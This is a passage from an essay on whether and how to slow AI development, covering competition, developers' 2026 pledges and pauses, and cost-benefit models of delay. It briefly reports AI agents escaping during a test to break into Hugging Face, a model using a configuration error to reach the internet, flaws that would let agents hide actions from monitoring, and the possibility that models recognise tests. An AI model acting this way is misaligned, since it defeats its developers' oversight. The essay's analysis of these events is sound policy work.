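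In a related model, *To regulate or not* (2019), a careless developer may suffer a disaster that ruins only itself. Armstrong and colleagues assume the reverse, and much of the disagreement about competition arises because people have different kinds of failure in mind. Competition gives a company a reason to avoid leaking customers' files, because it would lose those customers, but not to avoid killing everyone, because its competitors would lose just as much. Liability also fails in the second case, for the same reason as Hanson's insurance. Even for smaller harms, Amodei thinks liability must remain but is not enough without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

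Third, competition might help by leading companies to imitate each other's safety practices. Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

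This is plausible, because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, and many of those researchers are worried. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. But Amodei's evidence is his own recollection, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job. Mowshowitz also objects that a company that takes the lead to set an example makes its rivals hurry. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively.

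### A single project without rivals

Taken literally, Armstrong's model implies that it is safest to have only one team, which would have no reason to skip any precaution. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But their model assumes that a team knows how safe its AI is. A single project could be careful and still be wrong about its AI's safety, and it would have no competitor whose results might reveal the mistake. Its researchers also could not threaten to join a safer rival, and its customers could not switch to one.

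Outsiders already matter for this reason. Hugging Face detected July's break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A secret government project might have no such outsiders, and officials might cover up its accidents, as Soviet officials did with the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The model also counts only accidents as disasters, so an owner's use of a perfectly obedient superintelligence to seize power would count as a complete success.

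An enforceable limit on how fast several developers could advance AI would avoid some of the dangers of both arrangements. Researchers could still change employers and companies could still expose one another's mistakes, but nobody would gain by hurrying. In 2026, much of the industry's debate was about whether companies could get such a limit without a law.

### What developers promised in 2026

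Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires for more capable models. From 2023 it included a pledge to pause if those safeguards fell behind, but Anthropic dropped the pledge when it revised the policy in February 2026. By June the company had pledged instead to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. We would expect this change from a company that feared losing ground by stopping alone.

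In July employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI's growing role in building its successors, together with the Hugging Face break-in, had convinced him that developers must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
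2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Ya Libnan reports that Altman agreed with the essay within hours and that Hassabis and Musk supported its general direction.

The second step almost immediately ran into American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI, using the companies' public statements as evidence. The suit does not prove that any agreement exists, but it gives companies a reason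 to avoid the kind of arrangement that would reduce the danger most in Gan's model.

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than talk of a waiver suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". A law that set the pace for every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because each would be obeying the government rather than a private agreement with its rivals.

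On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or testing method. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and the companies do not have to publish what the auditors find.

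It also leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes. Gan calculates that if every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% but remained free to race, they would respond by putting 75% into capability research instead of 50%. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. If they also followed a common speed limit, the risk would be about 4%. Gan did not measure how well audits work, and an auditor who found a serious fault might persuade a board to delay a model. But no company has promised to wait for its auditor's approval.

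On 30 November several companies asked for binding rules. Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman suggested shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. Congress could answer much of that objection by applying the rules only to the largest training runs, but they would then not cover dangerous small models.

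### What they did

Anthropic kept its September promise about evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* says that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and that METR reported in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That finding supports Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down, and Anthropic's competitors can now read it.

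OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company restricted network access, set teams of agents to look for other ways out, and repaired the several they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

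OpenAI paused without waiting for its competitors to do the same, so competition does not always prevent a developer from stopping. But OpenAI had just lost control of one of its models, and another escape could have damaged the company in particular. *To regulate or not* describes this kind of failure, which gives even a selfish developer reason to be careful.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary caution, because Amodei says no incident caused it. The company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and held back the general release of some newer models. Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the lost time.

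Outsiders cannot confirm the original November date, as Tech Trenches points out. But Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. It released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so the delay did not interrupt its sales.

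The clearest sign of competitive pressure is that Amodei wants the law to make all developers wait 60 to 90 days, but his own company, Anthropic, waits only 14. He calls the 14-day wait a first experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it, so competition may not explain the whole difference. But a developer that thought 14 days was enough would not ask Congress to require at least 60.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026), who wants developers to stop altogether, supposes that six more generations of models will follow once AI begins to improve itself. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days, while the two-to-three-month wait that Amodei wants the law to require would add up to between 12 and 18 months. Both figures overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model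 while they wait.

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, no new law required any company to slow down. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), senior officials are due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of the president's announcement on 4 October, which means by about the beginning of February 2027. Before then, Anthropic must decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin the postponed training. It has said it will extend the delay if it decides they are not, but its rivals are not required to wait.

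## What delay costs and what it buys

A developer that waits alone may lose customers. If everyone waits, the harm falls on people whom advanced AI might have saved from disease or some other catastrophe. A ban could even raise the total risk of catastrophe if AI would have removed more danger than it brings.

### Dangers that AI might prevent

Yudkowsky wanted friendly AI to come before nanotechnology partly because AI is the only powerful technology that can have a conscience. A friendly AI could help with defences, and one in a nanotechnology laboratory could refuse to design weapons. He also believed AI was safer in itself, but noted that his argument required only that success with AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI.

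The order in which AI and nanotechnology arrive can affect humanity's chance of survival. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 20% chance of ending humanity, and that a friendly AI would cut the danger from nanotechnology to 2%. If AI comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.98, or about 78%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, unless researchers use the extra time to make AI safer. They would have to cut the risk from AI to below 2% for the delay to improve the chance of survival.

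This argument works only if the other technology is roughly as dangerous as AI and will arrive soon. Nobody has built the self-copying machines that Joy and Yudkowsky feared. Engineered disease is a more pressing danger today, and AI may make it worse before helping to prevent it. The argument also supports building AI only if the AI is friendly, because an uncontrollable one would add a danger without removing any.

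McGinnis argued more broadly that AI can help officials judge how new technologies will change society, because it can sort a growing mass of data and find consequences that people would miss. Biotechnology and nanotechnology may transform society, but they do not offer this help. He compared AI to a fire alarm. When people first built energy-hungry machines, hardly anyone recognised that they might warm the planet, and he expected newer technologies to leave less time to discover such effects. He also hoped AI would improve forecasts of earthquakes, storms and asteroids, and provide analysis good enough to calm false fears about useful inventions.

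Some of this has happened without superintelligence. In 2023 Google DeepMind's weather program GraphCast beat the leading conventional model on about 90% of the measures its makers compared. A ban on superintelligence would leave such programs legal, so McGinnis's argument is much stronger against Joy's relinquishment than against the narrower bans of 2026. Global warming is also an awkward example for him, because governments acted slowly for decades after scientists warned them, and better warnings would not have fixed that.

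Delay may do the most harm in medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would eventually prevent half of them, each year of delay would mean about 31 million more deaths. New treatments need trials and factories, but if those take the same time whenever the AI arrives, a one-year delay still postpones every cure by a year. Nobody knows what share of deaths superintelligence could prevent, or how many of them narrower medical AI could prevent during a ban.

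### What the time could buy

The main reason to wait is to do more alignment research. AI agents can already find fixes for known faults within days, so the slow part is discovering faults and building tests that people can trust. Extra years would help with both if researchers were allowed to keep using current models. A ban that shut those models down would waste much of the extra time. But if lessons from current models don't apply to much stronger ones, even a long delay will achieve little.

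Governments could use a delay to train inspectors, develop chips that resist tampering and negotiate with one another, but they could also waste it. Three and a half years after the open letter asked for a six-month pause, the leading American companies had signed only a voluntary accord.

Delay could also give the public a say. Superintelligence would put everybody at risk, including people who have no influence over the companies building it. More time would let voters learn what developers intend and elect representatives who will permit or forbid it. This is valuable even if the risk stays the same, because a danger people accept after a public debate is more legitimate than one a few executives impose on them. But some of the people with the most to gain from AI would die before the debate was over.

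### Chips and ideas that pile up

One objection to a pause is that it could make the eventual restart more dangerous. If companies stop training large models but keep making chips and improving their methods, they will have an unused surplus, or overhang, when the pause ends. They could then make years' worth of progress in weeks.

Yudkowsky made an early form of this argument in 2001. He expected a ban to slow AI research much more than it slowed the growth of computing power, so that whoever finally built AI would have faster machines to run it on. He thought this would shorten the time people had to react once an AI began to improve itself.

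Suppose that each year the supply of AI chips doubles and better methods triple what each chip can achieve, which is near the middle of the published estimates of algorithmic progress. After a three-year pause, developers could use 8 × 27, or 216, times as much effective computing power as when they stopped. Without a pause, they would have reached that level in several steps and might have learned from accidents at each one.

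A ban could also cover chips and research, and Bostrom acknowledges that Yudkowsky and Soares want one that does. If factories stopped adding to the supply of AI chips and restrictions on research cut the yearly improvement from 200% to 30%, the surplus after three years would be only 2.2-fold. Companies might also order fewer chips if they could not use them for training. When the pause ended, a law could raise the training limit gradually. If it allowed three times as much effective computing every six months, developers would need about two and a half years to use up even the 216-fold surplus.

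These replies answer the objection if governments design the ban well and end it in an orderly way. They are less convincing if a treaty collapses, because nobody would then obey a gradual schedule. Research is also much harder to restrict than chip factories. The objection is fairly strong against the pause in the American bill, which would stop training but not chip production. Sanders's earlier moratorium on data centres would at least have slowed the build-up of computing power.

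### A break-even rule

The simplest way to judge a delay is to compare the extinction risk it adds with how much it reduces the risk from AI. Suppose that superintelligence, if it went well, would remove all other extinction risks, and that these total 0.1% a year. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) imply a similar figure, about 0.07% a year, for dangers other than AI. A ten-year delay then adds about 10 × 0.1%, or 1 percentage point, of extinction risk. It is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that.

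More exactly, let *r* be the yearly risk that AI would remove, *T* the length of the delay in years, *p*₀ the risk from AI if people build it now and *p*₁ the risk if they wait. Delay gives humanity a better chance of survival if:

(1 − *r*)^*T* × (1 − *p*₁) > 1 − *p*₀

If the risk from AI today is 20%, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if researchers can get the risk below 19.2% in that time. That is a small reduction, so anyone who thinks the risk is that high and that alignment research works at all should favour the delay. If the risk is only 0.5%, a ten-year delay could not be worthwhile, because even removing the whole risk would gain less than the delay would lose.

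The answer changes if only people now alive count. At the present rate, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, or about 7% in ten years. If superintelligence would have saved all those people, a ten-year delay means they die whether or not humanity survives. The table adds this loss to the 0.1% yearly risk of extinction.

| Risk from AI now | Risk after ten years must be below, if humanity's survival is what counts | Risk after ten years must be below, if people now alive are what count |
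|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | No reduction is enough |
| 20% | 19.2% | 12.9% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 45.5% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 89.1% |

The first row matters because 5% was the median answer in the survey of AI researchers. Somebody who accepts that figure and cares only about people now alive should reject a ten-year delay, even if it would make AI perfectly safe. The longest delay they could accept is about six years. Somebody who cares about humanity's survival should accept a ten-year delay if it would cut the risk by a fifth.

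The last column somewhat overstates the loss from delay. It is calculated as if superintelligence would stop all ordinary deaths at once, and it doesn't count the years people would live while they waited. If superintelligence would prevent only half of those deaths, the loss over ten years would be under 4% instead of about 7%.

### What future generations would lose

Bostrom gave the classic argument for the middle column in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He began by arguing that if humanity could settle other star systems, each second of delay would waste the chance for many trillions of people to live. A utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, might therefore seem obliged to speed up technology.

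Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. The resources of space will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny share of them, while extinction loses them all. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

This conclusion assumes that it is bad if people who might have existed never do. Many people reject that premise, or at least would not let possible people outweigh those who are dying now. The 2003 paper noted that speed matters more to someone who counts only existing people. The conclusion also assumes that waiting lowers the total risk. If other dangers amount to 1% a year, even a utilitarian cannot wait long, because humanity would probably not survive a century.

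### How much risk is wealth worth?

Economists have asked what people would gain from AI during their own lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Jones imagined an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody.

Jones used what Americans pay to avoid danger to estimate that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of death therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. If the yearly chance of death were 2%, the cost would be 12% and society should switch the AI off at once.

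As people get richer, they have more to lose, so at some point they should stop running the AI. The best time to stop depends on how fast extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction.

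A longer life does not lose value the way extra money does. In a second model, Jones treated extinction as a one-time risk that people take when they adopt the AI. Keeping the assumption that each doubling of income adds half as much as the last, he found that people should accept a risk of up to 5% for faster growth alone, and up to 7% even for infinite wealth. But if the AI brought faster growth and also halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, they should accept a risk of up to 29%.

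Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones gave future years much more weight, the acceptable risk fell to 3% for an AI that brought only infinite wealth, but rose above 90% for one that also halved the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too.

These results depend on what would happen without the AI. In Jones's second model, people either adopt it or never get its benefits, so the results are evidence against a permanent ban but provide little evidence about a ten-year delay. Jones acknowledged that it might be best to wait while safety work could still lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, added pauses to the model. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and the corrected version showed that pausing was worthwhile in some cases.

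Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Anyone who thinks the loss of all future generations makes extinction worse should set the limits lower.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom's 2026 paper, like Jones's results on mortality, makes high risks look acceptable. It attracted attention because Bostrom had introduced many people to the danger of superintelligence, as Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 445*. Bostrom now thinks building superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

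His first calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Building it would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing them was below 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These figures, too, are arguments against a permanent ban.

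Bostrom then asked how long to wait if safety work lowers the risk every year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it halves every year, the best delay is 3.9 years. If it does not fall at all, people should go ahead without waiting. He concluded that the best delays are usually short unless the starting risk is very high and progress on safety is slow.

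That conclusion depends heavily on how often he assumes people die. His formula for the best delay in years is:

*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *s*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *s* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5%, because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. But that rate also implies that 22% of people would die in the next ten years, three times as many as at the present death rate. Most people now alive will die much later, when they are old.

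The next table applies his formula to a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. In the first row, the yearly loss is the 0.1% risk of extinction from the break-even rule, with *m*₁ set to zero.

| What counts | Yearly loss while waiting | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 29 years |
| People now alive, at today's death rate | 0.75% | 11 years |
| People now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 8 months |

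Eleven years is a little too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. At a death rate of 1% a year, the best delay would be about nine years. That is still much longer than eight months, and justifying it does not require concern for future generations.

Other choices about values also change the answer. In one of the cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year. Under Bostrom's basic calculation, the best choice is to go ahead immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to go ahead immediately. Discounting alone therefore overturns the basic result in this case, although Bostrom says such adjustments do not. He also wrote that the paper leaves out important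 factors, including the future generations at the centre of his 2003 argument.

The comparison with surgery is also weak because a patient chooses the operation for himself, while a developer would be choosing for everybody, including healthy children who could expect to live another 70 years. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. Those who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early date, and giving priority to the worst off would bring the best date forward. But many poor people die of diseases that existing medicines could prevent or cure, and governments could pay for those medicines without endangering anyone else.

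### When to pause

Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible, then pausing before putting it to general use. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the real system to study. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes possible and at 25% a year for the next year. Those 16 months would cut the risk by almost half, compared with 23% for five years of work before AGI at 5% a year.

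Bostrom chose these rates for illustration, but it is plausible that people learn more from the real system. OpenAI discovered how its agents behaved in groups only after it had built them. A pause that comes too early may also make people less willing to accept one later, when it would do more good. A ban meant to be temporary might never end, because each time it was due to expire there would be some reason to extend it. Bostrom thinks this is more likely under a single international body than among competing developers.

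But a late pause protects people only if they can study the finished system safely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, and a superintelligence might do the same. The pause would also come when the leading developer had most to gain by going ahead. Bostrom says any lead is a matter of months, so a developer that paused alone would be overtaken before the 16 months in his example were up. Companies or governments would have to agree on the pause beforehand.

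They would also need good tests. Bostrom considers a version with no fixed date, in which developers proceed only when test results are good enough, much as the ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence would end only after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. In his calculations, a dangerous system fails more tests than a safe one. But researchers would first need a way to stop models from recognising the tests, or would have to be prepared to extend the pause until they had one.
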